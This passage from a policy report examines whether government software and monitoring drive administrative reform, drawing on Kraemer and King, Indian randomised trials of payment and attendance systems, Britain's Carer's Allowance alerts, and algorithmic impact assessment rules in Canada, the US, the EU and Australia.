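The Senate's examples from Justice and Labor might encourage supporters of the catalyst view, since work there seems to have changed after the technology arrived. The American researchers Kenneth Kraemer and John Leslie King had spent 35 years studying whether this happens in general. In *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (2003), they tested four claims against studies of American government.

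| Claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Computers can reform public administration | They help with some reforms that people already expect, but do not cause reform |
| Computing changes how organisations are structured | It changes little and mostly reinforces the existing structure |
| Used properly, it benefits managers, staff, citizens and government as a whole | The main benefits go to the functions that those in power favour |
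| Managers miss the benefits because they don't understand the technology or won't pursue it | Managers understand it well and push it hard where it serves their interests |

Kraemer and King's explanation is that senior managers decide what to buy and what to use it for. These managers want better information, more control over resources and something visible to show for their money. They seldom want a system that would weaken their own position. Kraemer and King think supporters of reform through computing are usually wrong to assume that the people in charge want their organisations to change.

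In the 1970s, the federal government and many states and cities paid for systems to let local social services share information about clients and needs. The sponsors hoped that agencies that shared data would also begin to plan and budget together, which ordinary reforms had failed to achieve. The local agencies saw no benefit to themselves, so the systems fell out of use and the reform ended too.

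In city governments, computing strengthened whoever ran the city, whether that was a professional manager or an elected mayor. Studies of staffing also found that similar technology had opposite effects depending on who controlled it. Middle managers tended to use it to increase their own numbers, while top managers tended to use it to reduce the number of middle managers, especially when money was short.

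Robodebt fits this account well, since the department's leaders used software to get the savings they needed. Kraemer and King also judge that computing changes government far less than legislatures and courts do, and in Australia a lawsuit ended income averaging.

### The accounting exception

Kraemer and King allow one exception that closely resembles the catalyst view. When governments computerised their accounts, finance directors and department heads often had to reveal long-established practices that did not meet professional standards, and some resisted. The new systems also made it easier for elected officials and citizens to see and control how government used its money.

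Computing did expose bad practice in this case, but reformers had been demanding central budgets and professional accounts since the early twentieth century. By the time computers arrived, there was a standard for good accounting, and elected officials had their own reasons to enforce it. For wrongful denials of benefits, there is seldom a standard or a reason for officials to enforce one. HMRC, for instance, had set no limit on how many eligible families it could acceptably cut off, so nobody could use its records to show that it had exceeded one. If the accounting case is a guide, agencies will more often fix the problems that software exposes where someone has already set such a limit and has the power to enforce it.

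### Weaknesses in the case against the catalyst view

The argument that computing reinforces existing power can be made to fit nearly any result. In the 1980s and 1990s, Santa Monica, California, ran a public network through which residents could get information, send email and hold discussions with the city government. This looks like a reform that brought citizens closer to their government, but Kraemer and King count it as reinforcement because the city was already liberal and favoured public participation. A critic could fairly ask what success they would have accepted as reform. The findings on middle managers are more convincing because in that case the theory predicts the direction of change.

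They also define reform narrowly, as a dramatic or fundamental change in an organisation's form rather than steady improvement. If a welfare office dropped just one bad target because of what its software revealed, that would be enough to support the catalyst view, but studies of dramatic change could miss it.

Kraemer and King also question whether government needs reform. They think hierarchical offices do complicated work reasonably well, and complain that reformers rarely say what is broken. That is a fair complaint about many digital strategies, but it has less force when a fraud programme wrongly accuses thousands of people, because the fault is obvious.

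Jane Fountain, an American political scientist, reached a similar conclusion about the internet. Kraemer and King recount that she had expected it to overwhelm resistance in federal agencies and change them rapidly. Research inside those agencies suggested instead that even the most innovative uses "typically work at the surface of operations" and are accepted because they leave political relationships alone. Fountain still called technology a catalyst for social, economic and political change. Both can be true if technology greatly changes how people live and work but has little effect on who answers to whom inside a government department.

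### How far the American evidence carries

Most of the studies behind these findings come from American cities and federal agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s. Kraemer and King accept that other countries may differ, but argue that the effect should have been easy to find in the United States, which had spent heavily on computing and had a long tradition of reform. They also point out that the research tracked changes in particular tasks, regardless of the machine used. However, they admit that careful studies of computing's effects on government almost disappeared after the 1980s, so even in 2003 they had little new evidence.

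The bigger limitation is that the older systems mainly kept accounts, sent bills and processed text, while officials went on deciding cases. Software that decides cases can change an organisation much more, as it did in the Dutch student grant office, where clerks went from judging claims to typing in forms. The conclusion that computing barely alters structure is therefore out of date for automated decisions. The point about control has probably become more important, since whoever sets the rules of such a system now settles thousands of cases that officials used to judge one by one.

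These studies are also comparisons and case histories, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a computer from the reasons for buying it. Field experiments with monitoring technology, mostly in poorer countries, separate the two better.

Business offers more hopeful examples, but they depend on pressure that public bodies seldom face. Kraemer and King describe how the computer maker Dell began building machines to order, a method well suited to the internet. Computing changed the industry quickly because rivals were losing customers and had to copy Dell's method. A welfare agency may lose nothing by ignoring what its software reveals.

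### Denmark and Britain

Denmark has tried to reform its laws before its computing. Since July 2018, Danish ministries have had to draft new laws so that public bodies can administer them digitally. The laws need simple rules, definitions that agencies can share and, where a case needs no personal judgement, objective criteria that software can apply. Ministries have to consider how officials will carry out a law before Parliament votes on it, earlier than any check on a computer purchase.

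Such a rule might have exposed the mismatch between Australia's fortnightly benefits and its yearly tax records before Robodebt began. But a department short of money might well have responded by making income averaging legal, which would have been cheaper than collecting pay records for each fortnight. The law would then have been ready for software but still unfair.

By 2026 Danish ministries had been drafting under this rule for eight years. It changed how they write legislation, which the Clinger-Cohen Act doesn't address, since an American agency can't rewrite the statute it administers. The rule's effect on the decisions people receive is harder to judge because it began for all ministries at once and applied only to new legislation, so there is no obvious group of similar laws to compare. It also doesn't remove the savings targets or funding conditions that affect how agencies use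 the laws.

Britain's State of Digital Government Review, published in January 2025, attributed the disappointing results of earlier digital programmes to problems with leadership, structure, measurement, skills and funding. Some of these problems involve incentives. For instance, senior officials gained little from making services more reliable, and funding favoured new programmes over the upkeep of existing systems. These faults had survived decades of computer use in British departments, which is evidence against the stronger forms of the catalyst view, although the review did bring the faults together in one public document.

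The government has since merged several central digital teams into a larger Government Digital Service and begun to test funding that arrives in stages. Measurement seems to have improved less. In June 2026 HMRC still had no metric for what Child Benefit claimants went through, though HMRC is only one department and 18 months is a short time in which to change how a government measures itself. The review had blamed poor incentives, but it also produced the £45 billion savings estimate that MPs later criticised for encouraging over-optimism.

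## Can technology that exposes wrongdoing force reform?

Economists have run several randomised trials in India of systems meant to catch officials who steal or stay away from work. Chance determined which offices got the technology first, so the results do not depend on which offices wanted it. These trials provide the best evidence for the catalyst view and some of the best evidence against it.

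### Two reforms that reduced theft

India's rural employment guarantee promises every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Local officials record who worked, so they can invent workers, or credit real ones with extra days, and keep the wages. Economists call this lost money "leakage".

*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied a new way of paying these workers, and some pensioners, in the state of Andhra Pradesh. Recipients got a smartcard that held their fingerprints, and a village agent scanned a finger before handing over cash. The state let the researchers randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, introduced the cards. The 45 comparison subdistricts waited at least two years longer than the 112 that went first.

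After two years, only about half of payments in the first group used the cards. Even so, households there earned 24% more from the work programme than households in the comparison group, and the government spent no more. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that leakage of wages fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. Workers also received their wages six to ten days sooner, and 90% of those who had used the cards preferred them to the old system.

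The cards changed the financial incentives of the people handling the money. Officials could no longer easily claim wages in a villager's name without the villager knowing. Some officials seem to have responded by providing the work they had been claiming for, since the share of households with work rose by 7.1 percentage points, from 42%. The banks that ran the system earned a 2% commission on payments in villages that had switched to the cards, which gave them a reason to switch more villages.

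Bihar, a poorer state, instead changed how village councils received wage money. Councils had been paid in advance. To get more, a council had to declare that it had spent the last instalment and get approval from two higher levels of government. The workers' names often reached the public database months later, when an auditor could no longer check them properly. Under the reform, a council received wage money only after it had entered the workers' names, but the money then came automatically, without approval from higher officials.

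In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2022) randomised this reform across 195 subdistricts with 33 million people. Over seven months, spending was 24% lower in the 69 reformed subdistricts than in the other 126. Households in the reformed subdistricts reported no less work, and surveyors found as many completed projects. The number of listed workers who could not be found in the census fell by 5%. Local officials also declared less personal wealth, though those figures are noisy.

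The workers gained almost nothing from this. In late 2012 they waited about 70 days for their wages in the ordinary blocks and 46 days longer in the reformed ones, partly because village officials had to travel to the block office to enter the names. The savings went to the central government, which paid for the programme.

Neither reform relied on exposure alone. District officials in Bihar had earlier ignored an instruction to top up village accounts whenever the balance fell below 100,000 rupees. The state succeeded only when software released the money without the officials' involvement. This differs from the mechanism in the catalyst view, where someone sees a record of bad practice and decides to act on it.

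### How the reforms nearly died

Bihar cancelled its reform in April 2013, after officials who had lost income lobbied against it. The new system's figures helped their case because they showed lower spending and later payments, which could also have meant that the programme was failing. The researchers' household survey could show whether spending had fallen because of less theft or less work, but it was not finished until that summer.

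The central government then used the full results to argue for a similar system across the country, and by 2015 nearly every state had adopted one. Spending on wages fell by 19% in the year a district switched and stayed lower for several years, so officials do not seem to have found a way around the system. But nobody surveyed households about the national system, so spending could have fallen partly because people received less work.

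Andhra Pradesh nearly scrapped its cards in 2013 as well. Local officials passed complaints about the cards up to political leaders much more often than praise. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, the state kept the cards partly because of the trial's results and its data on what recipients preferred.

In both states, the people who lost money influenced what their superiors heard, and a survey of ordinary households corrected the resulting impression. This is a problem for the catalyst view because, although digital records made theft harder, politicians who had only those records and their officials' stories could easily have concluded that the reforms had failed.

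### Attendance clocks and the people who excuse absence

A 2003 survey found that rural health posts in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, were closed 56% of the time, mostly because the nurse was absent. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, tested a scheme to reduce these absences. Seva Mandir, a local charity, installed time-stamping machines in 33 randomly chosen posts out of 72 with one nurse, and in 16 out of 28 with two. On certain days the nurse had to stamp a register three times. The district's chief health officer announced that nurses who missed more than half of these days in a month would lose pay, and would be suspended after a second such month.

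The scheme worked well at first. From May to October 2006, unannounced visitors to the single-nurse posts found the nurse present on 59% of monitored days, compared with 30% in posts without machines. Over the following eight months, the figure was 43% in both groups. The posts with two nurses kept some improvement for longer but had lost it by the end.

The official records hardly showed this decline. Nurses reported more broken machines, some of which looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Supervisors also accepted more and more "exempt days", when nurses were supposedly doing other work, such as surveys or immunisations, that nobody could check. Seva Mandir sent the chief health officer graphs of the rising exemptions, so the officer could see that the scheme was failing.

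Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster offer a plausible explanation. The head of the district had proposed the idea, so health officials could hardly refuse it, but they were the ones who had to face angry nurses. Excusing absences let them satisfy both sides. Patients put little pressure on the officials, because most had already turned to private doctors and traditional healers, and few came back even while the nurses were turning up.

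Seva Mandir had earlier used a similar method on teachers in its own schools, halving their 40% absence rate. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* describes how cameras recorded attendance, which determined the teachers' salaries. The charity paid these teachers and wanted them in class. It could monitor the nurses just as closely, but it could not dock their pay. The comparison is only suggestive, because the teachers also had less secure jobs than government nurses.

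In 2010 the health department of Karnataka, a richer state, designed a system to monitor its own staff. It scanned clinic workers' thumbs when they arrived and left, and sent the results to a central office each day. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) reports a trial in which 140 of 322 clinics in five districts were randomly assigned to receive the system. Attendance rose by 14.7% overall, and by 18% among nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians. It did not measurably change among doctors, who had been present only 36% of the time before the trial.

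The department had planned to deduct unexplained absences from workers' paid leave, but it almost never did. A deduction required a written notice, time for the worker to reply, a recommendation from a local officer, approval by a state director and action by a separate accounting department. Local officers approved nearly all requests for exemptions. At an early training session, an official from the state headquarters told clinic staff that she was reluctant to deduct their leave or pay.

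Senior officials had a respectable reason to be lenient with doctors, who were hard to recruit to rural clinics because they could earn more in private practice. Nurses had fewer good alternatives, so the state could ask more of them. When Dhaliwal and Hanna presented the results, the officials decided not to extend the system because nobody at any level was willing to enforce the penalties.

The evidence from Karnataka still provides some support for the catalyst view. Nurses came to work more often even though they were rarely punished for absence, so monitoring seems to have had some effect by itself, though staff may have expected penalties that never came. The share of babies born underweight was 4.6 percentage points lower in areas with monitored clinics, from a base of 17.7%, but this estimate is imprecise and relies on birth weights reported by mothers.

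But mothers in those areas also paid more for their deliveries and knew about fewer of the state benefits they were due. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made up for the burden of monitoring by taking money in other ways. If so, the clinics fit Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, in which pressure to do well on a measured task worsens performance on an unmeasured one. J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* describes ending the programme as saving taxpayers millions of dollars. That is fair with regard to doctors, but the state also gave up an improvement among nurses that it could have tried to build on.

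In February 2026 Karnataka tried again, announcing that it will calculate government doctors' pay from the days and hours that a face-recognition system verifies (Annapurna, 2026, *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial recognition attendance*). The announcement followed complaints that doctors had registered their attendance on biometric machines and then left. Linking attendance records to salary could remove the chain of approvals that defeated the earlier system. However, it would not reduce the shortage of doctors, so officials may still want to grant exceptions.

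### When the check falls on the claimant

A poor family whose fingerprint fails to scan may have nobody to complain to, unlike a nurse who loses a day's pay and can go to a supervisor who knows them. Jharkhand, another Indian state, introduced fingerprint checks for people collecting subsidised food. Corruption fell during the reforms, but Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, found that between 1.5 million and 2 million entitled people lost access to their benefits at some point.

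The randomised part of the study is narrower than this summary suggests. The researchers randomised which areas got the fingerprint checks first, in a sample representing 15.1 million people. The state later began to reconcile the grain that dealers received with their recorded sales, and the researchers studied this step by comparing periods before and after it. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, they agree that only the results for the fingerprint checks are experimental. In a rejoinder on the same site, Jean Drèze and colleagues object that popular accounts gave the impression that a trial had shown the fingerprint checks to reduce theft, when it had not. Their objection matters here because reduced theft was supposed to justify the harm to recipients.

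Jharkhand had also cancelled many ration cards between 2016 and 2018 because it said the holders did not exist. The Wire reports that close to 88% of the cancelled cards in the researchers' sample belonged to genuine households. A government that measured fraud prevention by the number of cards cancelled would have counted these households' cards as frauds prevented.

Fingerprints alone probably do not explain the difference between Jharkhand and Andhra Pradesh. Andhra Pradesh never made fingerprints compulsory, and even after a village had switched, its agent used paper records to pay people who had no card. Muralidharan and colleagues first saw this as a loophole, and it may have let some invented workers stay on the rolls. They later came to think it was an important reason genuine recipients did not lose their money. An earlier version of the Jharkhand study, also called *Identity Verification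 Standards in Welfare Programs*, attributes most of the harm there to decisions about how to manage the transition.

These cases complicate a lesson from Rajasthan. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors with any discretion over incentives will quickly undermine them. Supervisors in Rajasthan used their discretion to excuse colleagues, but agents in Andhra Pradesh used theirs to pay poor people whom the technology could not identify. An agency that removes all discretion will stop both practices, so it has to decide separately who may excuse an official and who may pay a claimant.

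### Unchecked alerts about carers

Britain pays Carer's Allowance to people who spend much of the week looking after someone. A carer who earns even slightly more than a weekly limit loses the whole allowance. HMRC's computers alert the Department for Work and Pensions when a carer may have earned too much, so the department can stop the payments before a large debt builds up.

The minister Stephen Timms told MPs that the department had checked only about half of its alerts about possible Carer's Allowance overpayments, according to Westminster Brief's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*. Overpayments it already knew about therefore continued for months, and carers then received demands to repay them.

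Suppose, using invented figures, that the allowance is £80 a week and a carer earns £10 a week over the limit. If the department acts on the alert after four weeks, the carer owes £320. If it takes a year, they owe £4,160, although they earned only £520 too much. Each week of delay adds £80 to the carer's debt. The delay costs the department much less, because it can try to recover the money. Checking the alert, however, takes staff time straight away.

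This system met most of the requirements supporters of the catalyst view might list. The information was automatic and prompt, and it went to the only body that could stop the payments. But the alerts pointed to a problem with the carer's claim, and nobody outside the department could easily see how many it had ignored. Centre for Care's *The Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) credits Patrick Butler's reporting in the *Guardian* with exposing the scale of the overpayments. The government then commissioned a review from Liz Sayce, an expert on disability policy.

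The government published Sayce's report in November 2025. It accepted 38 of the 40 recommendations in full or in part, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2026). In April 2026 it gave more detail of its plan to reassess cases in which officials may have relied on faulty guidance about averaging fluctuating earnings. Some carers may therefore have repaid money they did not owe.

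Timms also told MPs that the government was considering a taper, which would reduce the allowance gradually as earnings rise. In the example, a taper of 50 pence in the pound would cut the year's debt from £4,160 to £260, so an ignored alert would do far less damage. But he warned that introducing it would not be quick. Sending every alert to the carer as well would be a cheaper fix, since the carer loses money when nobody acts on one.

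### Who has to act, and what they gain

The outcomes in these cases depended largely on whether the people who could act on the information had a reason to, and whether those who stood to lose could stop them.

| Case | Who had to act | Did acting benefit them? | Could the losers block it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh payments | State leaders | Yes, recipients got more at no extra cost in benefits | Almost | Leakage of wages fell 41% |
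| Bihar pilot | State leaders | Hardly, since the savings went elsewhere | Yes | Cancelled after seven months |
| National version of the Bihar reform | Central government | Yes, it paid the wages | No | Wage spending fell 19% and stayed lower |
| Rajasthan nurses | Nurses' supervisors | No, it brought them complaints | Yes, through exemptions | Early gains disappeared |
| Karnataka clinics | State and local health officials | Not much, as they feared losing doctors | Yes | Modest gains, then the pilot ended |
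| Jharkhand rations | State government | Yes, it wanted to stop false claims | Mostly not | Corruption fell and entitled people lost food |
| British carers' alerts | Benefits department | Not much, as it could recover the debt later | They did not need to | About half went unchecked |

Bihar is the most convincing of these cases because two governments saw evidence about almost the same reform. The state faced the complaints and cancelled the reform, while the central government kept the savings and expanded it. The central government also had the finished survey by then, so its financial interest may not fully explain its decision. In Rajasthan, better information would probably have changed little, because the chief health officer already had the graphs.

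Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, especially one drawn from those same cases. Robodebt, which was not among them, offers a rough check. The department needed the savings and kept averaging incomes despite receiving thousands of complaints.

Jharkhand shows that these conditions help predict whether a government will act, but not whether it will act well. The losers there could do little to stop the government, partly because they were poor and had little influence. Weak opposition is an advantage when the losers are officials who steal, but it removes a safeguard when they are people entitled to food.

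The trials also don't demonstrate the strongest version of the catalyst view, in which an agency repairs its own incentives because of what its automated records show. Both successful reforms began with senior officials who already wanted less theft and chose technology to reduce it, much as Kraemer and King would expect. Karnataka's new salary rule may come closer, because it changes an incentive after years of visible staff absence. If the state enforces the rule, the change will have come about 15 years after the first system was designed.

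### From attendance to judgement

A visitor can check in minutes whether a worker exists or a nurse is in the building. Software that decides whether someone is too ill to work, or meant to commit fraud, makes a judgement that a second person may have to reconsider from the beginning. Its records show that it refused a claim but not whether the refusal was wrong, so even a perfect log of such decisions would reveal much less than a list of invented workers.

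Stopping false payments also saves the government money, while correcting wrongful denials increases its spending. The Bihar reform survived because the central government wanted to save money, but that motive would work against a reform that restored benefits to people.

Andhra Pradesh also had an unusual amount to gain from the cards, since its figures suggest that nearly a third of the wage money went missing without them. A country whose officials rarely steal benefits would gain much less from the same checks, while its claimants would still face the risk of a failed scan. Muralidharan and colleagues add that Andhra Pradesh had a reputation for good administration and that its senior managers spent a lot of time on the project, so even other Indian states might not match its results.

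Some findings should carry over better, because they concern organisations more than machines. A supervisor who can excuse a nurse's absence is in much the same position as a manager who can dismiss a warning about a faulty program. Outside checks on a random sample of refused claims would serve the same purpose as the household surveys. Bihar's survey came too late to save the pilot. An agency that automates judgements would need the results of its checks while it could still change course, and someone with the power to act on them even when the corrections cost money.

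## Do impact assessments catch bad incentives before deployment?

Some governments require agencies to look for harm before an automated system goes live by completing an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of the system's likely effects. If these reviews reliably exposed bad incentives, an agency could fix the ones they found instead of every target and budget rule it works under. Canada has required these assessments of its federal agencies since 2019, so it has some of the longest experience with them.

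### How Canada scores a system

Canada's rules come from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees the management of federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in a decision about a client, from fixed rules to neural networks. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for the algorithmic impact assessment, though a team usually does the work. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), for work permits at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), lists the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A".

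The team answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures that are supposed to reduce the risk. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the risk questions these weights:

| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
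| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Effects on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The team's risk score, as a percentage of the 169 possible points, sets the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, and a team that earns at least 80% of them can reduce its risk score by 15%.

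Suppose a project scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If the team earns 62 points for mitigation, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the project drops to Level II. Under the directive's 2023 text, a person then no longer has to make the final decision in each case, and the department's top civil servant no longer has to approve the system. A team with 60 mitigation points therefore has a good reason to add another safeguard, or to describe an existing one generously. Teams could do the latter because they fill in the form themselves, but there is no evidence that they have.

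A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is suitably strict for mitigation questions, but it is harder to defend for risk questions because it gives unknown risks the lowest score. A team that has never checked whether its decisions are hard to reverse will get a lower risk score than one that checked and found that they are.

Under the 2023 text, a Level I system needs no outside review. Level II and III systems must be reviewed by at least one qualified expert, and Level IV systems by at least two. The department chooses the experts, who can be academics, contractors or federal officials, and publishes their review or a summary of it before launch. Only a Level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval. Later amendments require departments to approve their own assessments.

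The team fills in the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, then publishes the second version. It must also consult the department's lawyers from the start and monitor the system's results afterwards. If a department breaks these rules, the Treasury Board can impose any penalty that federal financial law allows.

### What the form asks about motives

The ten questions about the project account for 13% of the available risk points. In some of them, the team selects its reasons for automating from a list that includes a backlog of cases and lower costs, and describes the expected benefits, including performance against targets. Recent versions also include a question about any trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives, the closest the form comes to addressing incentives. A candid team at the invented debt agency could write there that the agency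 gains from true debts but bears none of the harm from false ones.

The team completing the impact assessment form does not have to disclose whether a budget already counts on the savings, whether anyone's promotion depends on them, or how a contractor earns its fee. Performance targets appear on the form as evidence of benefits, not as a possible cause of harm. Robodebt's managers could have entered their forecast savings as a benefit. The scheme would probably still have received a high score, because it affected people's finances and used their tax records. A high score would have brought extra safeguards, but it would not have revealed that the department could not afford to stop the scheme.

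The duty to update an assessment also has a gap. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a new assessment when a department significantly modifies a system. A department that changed only the checks its staff carry out, as HMRC did when it moved its payroll check, might not realise it needed one.

The format also discourages explanation. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment and criticised its yes-or-no questions, such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" An official who wants the project to go ahead can answer no without giving a reason.

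### A visa system's assessment

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the published assessment of the software IRCC uses to sort visitor visa applications. The software divides applications into tiers by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer still screens every applicant and makes the final decision, without seeing the software's rules or analysis. This design is sensible because an error by the software is more likely to help an applicant than to hurt one.

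The assessment put the system at Level II. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", mainly because the software only sorts and approves. Das and colleagues found that the assessment gave little detail about which facts the software uses, how it defines complexity, or how the sorting affects what happens to an application. Only nine of the 65 risk questions required a written explanation. The assessment mentioned bias tests and data quality checks, but noted that much of this material was not public.

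The missing detail matters because IRCC (2022) wanted the system to help with a growing number of applications. If ministers judge the department by its average processing time, it can improve that average by approving simple cases in days, even if complicated ones wait longer than before. A reader of the assessment could not tell whether this was happening, but published waiting times for each tier would show it.

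Das and colleagues also read applicants' posts on Reddit. Some described waits and refusals that disrupted job offers or kept parents away from a birth. Only about 5% of the posts collected were about visitor visas, and the people who write them are not typical applicants. They also could not know whether the software had caused a delay. But the posts do show that waiting can itself be a serious harm, which the assessment hardly considered.

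The timing also left outsiders little chance to object. IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* dates the first pilot, on applications from China, to 2018, before the directive existed. IRCC published the assessment on 21 January 2022, according to its *CIMM* (2023), a reply to members of Parliament. Three days later it announced it was extending the system to every visitor-visa application from abroad. The peer review it published was from 2018, and IRCC acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page that this review does not cover everything in the directive.

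That review, by Canada's National Research Council, was useful on technical matters. It praised the software's simple decision tree but suggested trying more complex models. IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The reviewers mostly examined the modelling rather than how officers make decisions.

### What Canada's record shows

IRCC told MPs that it had published seven assessments by December 2023. Other departments may have been less diligent. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) doubted that departments always completed the form when they should. He cited a newspaper report that the privacy commissioner had found National Defence skirting the rules.

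Lateness seems to have been a wider problem. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication among the directive's challenges, along with peer review and the reasons for automation. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), 2023 amendments required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review before launching a system.

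In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems, which should eventually make missing assessments easier to spot. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in 42 federal bodies, 86% of them for internal use. Many of these probably make no decision about anyone and need no assessment, so the register can't yet provide a compliance rate. It also includes little about the training and judgement staff need to use the systems.

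Nobody seems to have counted the Canadian projects that an assessment changed or stopped. They would be hard to count because departments only have to publish the final version before launch. A team that filled in the form during design, saw a serious problem and dropped the project might leave no public record. Assessments may therefore prevent more harm than the published ones suggest, but there is no way to tell how much.

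### Rules in the United States, Europe and Australia

The American rule is stricter than Canada's in one respect. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The standards include testing before deployment and a pre-deployment impact assessment, reviewed by someone in the agency who did not work on the system. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply.

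But the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a standard that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to explain the waiver in writing and report it to OMB, but doesn't need OMB's permission. An agency that depends on a system's savings could easily see any delay as an unacceptable obstacle. The assessment covers expected benefits and costs, so forecast savings would count in a system's favour. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, but the states run much of American welfare.

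Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. These include systems that help decide who receives a welfare benefit or has to pay one back. The public body describes how it will use the system, whom the system may harm, how staff will supervise it and how people can complain. It then sends the results to a national regulator. The regulator can act against a system that breaks the law, but Article 27 does not require the regulator's approval before launch.

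This duty was set to begin in August 2026, but in June EU governments agreed to postpone the obligations for this class of system until 2 December 2027 (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Parliament had already backed the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (McGinley, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, 2026).

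In December 2025, Australia changed its AI policy to require federal agencies to assess uses of AI that could cause significant harm or materially influence official decisions. It has been phasing in the requirement since then. Senior people in the agency oversee the riskiest uses, but the agency itself decides whether to go ahead.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Who decides on launch? | Does anyone outside the agency have to approve? |
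|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Yes | The department | Only at Level IV |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | The agency | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | No, postponed to December 2027 | The public body | No |
| Australia's AI policy | Still phasing in | The agency | No |

None of the four requires an agency to examine its own targets or budget rules. The American, European and Australian rules also apply only to AI, which generally excludes software that follows fixed instructions. Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic, so these three would probably not have required an assessment of it, but Canada's broader definition would have covered it.

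### When the assessor wants the system

Selbst, an American law professor, points out that only the people who build a system know enough to assess it, and they usually want it to go ahead. Selbst's article is about companies, where pursuit of profit and fear of lawsuits give staff reasons not to look too hard for harm early on. It leaves public bodies for a separate discussion because their circumstances differ.

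The argument still applies fairly well to public bodies. A department has no shareholders, but it may need savings just as badly. In Canada, the official responsible for the assessment also runs the programme that would use the software, and the official's department picks the peer reviewers. American agencies had a similar conflict of interest when they certified their own redesigned procedures under the Clinger-Cohen Act. Selbst adds that assessments are most useful when the people with the relevant knowledge have too little reason to investigate. The bad incentives that make an assessment necessary therefore make it less likely to be honest.

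Some agencies nevertheless do these assessments well. Since 2002, the US Congress has required federal agencies to assess the effect on privacy before they buy or build systems that hold personal information. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared how two departments did this when each wanted to put radio chips in travel documents. These chips can be read from a distance, so a stranger might be able to identify or track the person carrying one.

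The State Department planned to put radio chips in American passports. Its impact assessment was less than two pages long and didn't mention the chips or any risk they might create. Staff had discussed whether the chips could be read secretly as early as January 2003, but the department didn't order tests until February 2005, several months after completing the assessment. Following public criticism, it added a shielded cover, a locking code and encryption, and the passports came out a year late.

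The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry. It produced two assessments, of eight and 33 pages, which described how the data would move, what could go wrong and what the department would do about it. Officials met privacy and immigration groups and changed the design in response. The department dropped the chips in 2007 because they could not confirm who had left the country, which was their main purpose. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the close scrutiny that began with the assessments made this decision much easier.

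Homeland Security and the State Department had the same legal duty and almost no supervision from the White House or Congress. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference between them mainly to Nuala O'Connor Kelly, Homeland Security's chief privacy officer. Congress had created her post, and she reported directly to the head of the department, who supported her. She prevented the department and the White House from editing her office's assessments. She hired privacy specialists and placed some of them inside individual programmes, including the one for foreign visitors. She also set up a committee of outside experts that met quarterly and questioned officials about their projects. At the State Department, the senior official for privacy was an assistant secretary with many other duties, and the post was vacant for more than a year.

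Homeland Security had at least as much reason as the State Department to put security before privacy, and nobody fixed its incentives first. But it had an official whose own success depended on protecting privacy and who was independent enough to insist on it. This is encouraging for the conditional view, because creating such a post is much easier than changing a whole department's incentives.

However, two programmes are a small sample, and Bamberger and Mulligan call their analysis preliminary. Broader evidence partly supports them. CDT (2008), a digital-rights group, told the Senate that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, while those at Homeland Security were 25 to 35. But by the government's figures, Homeland Security had no complete and current assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one. The State Department reported having them for 151% of its systems,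 an impossible figure that Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to differences in terminology. Counting assessments was evidently a poor way to judge how seriously a department took privacy.

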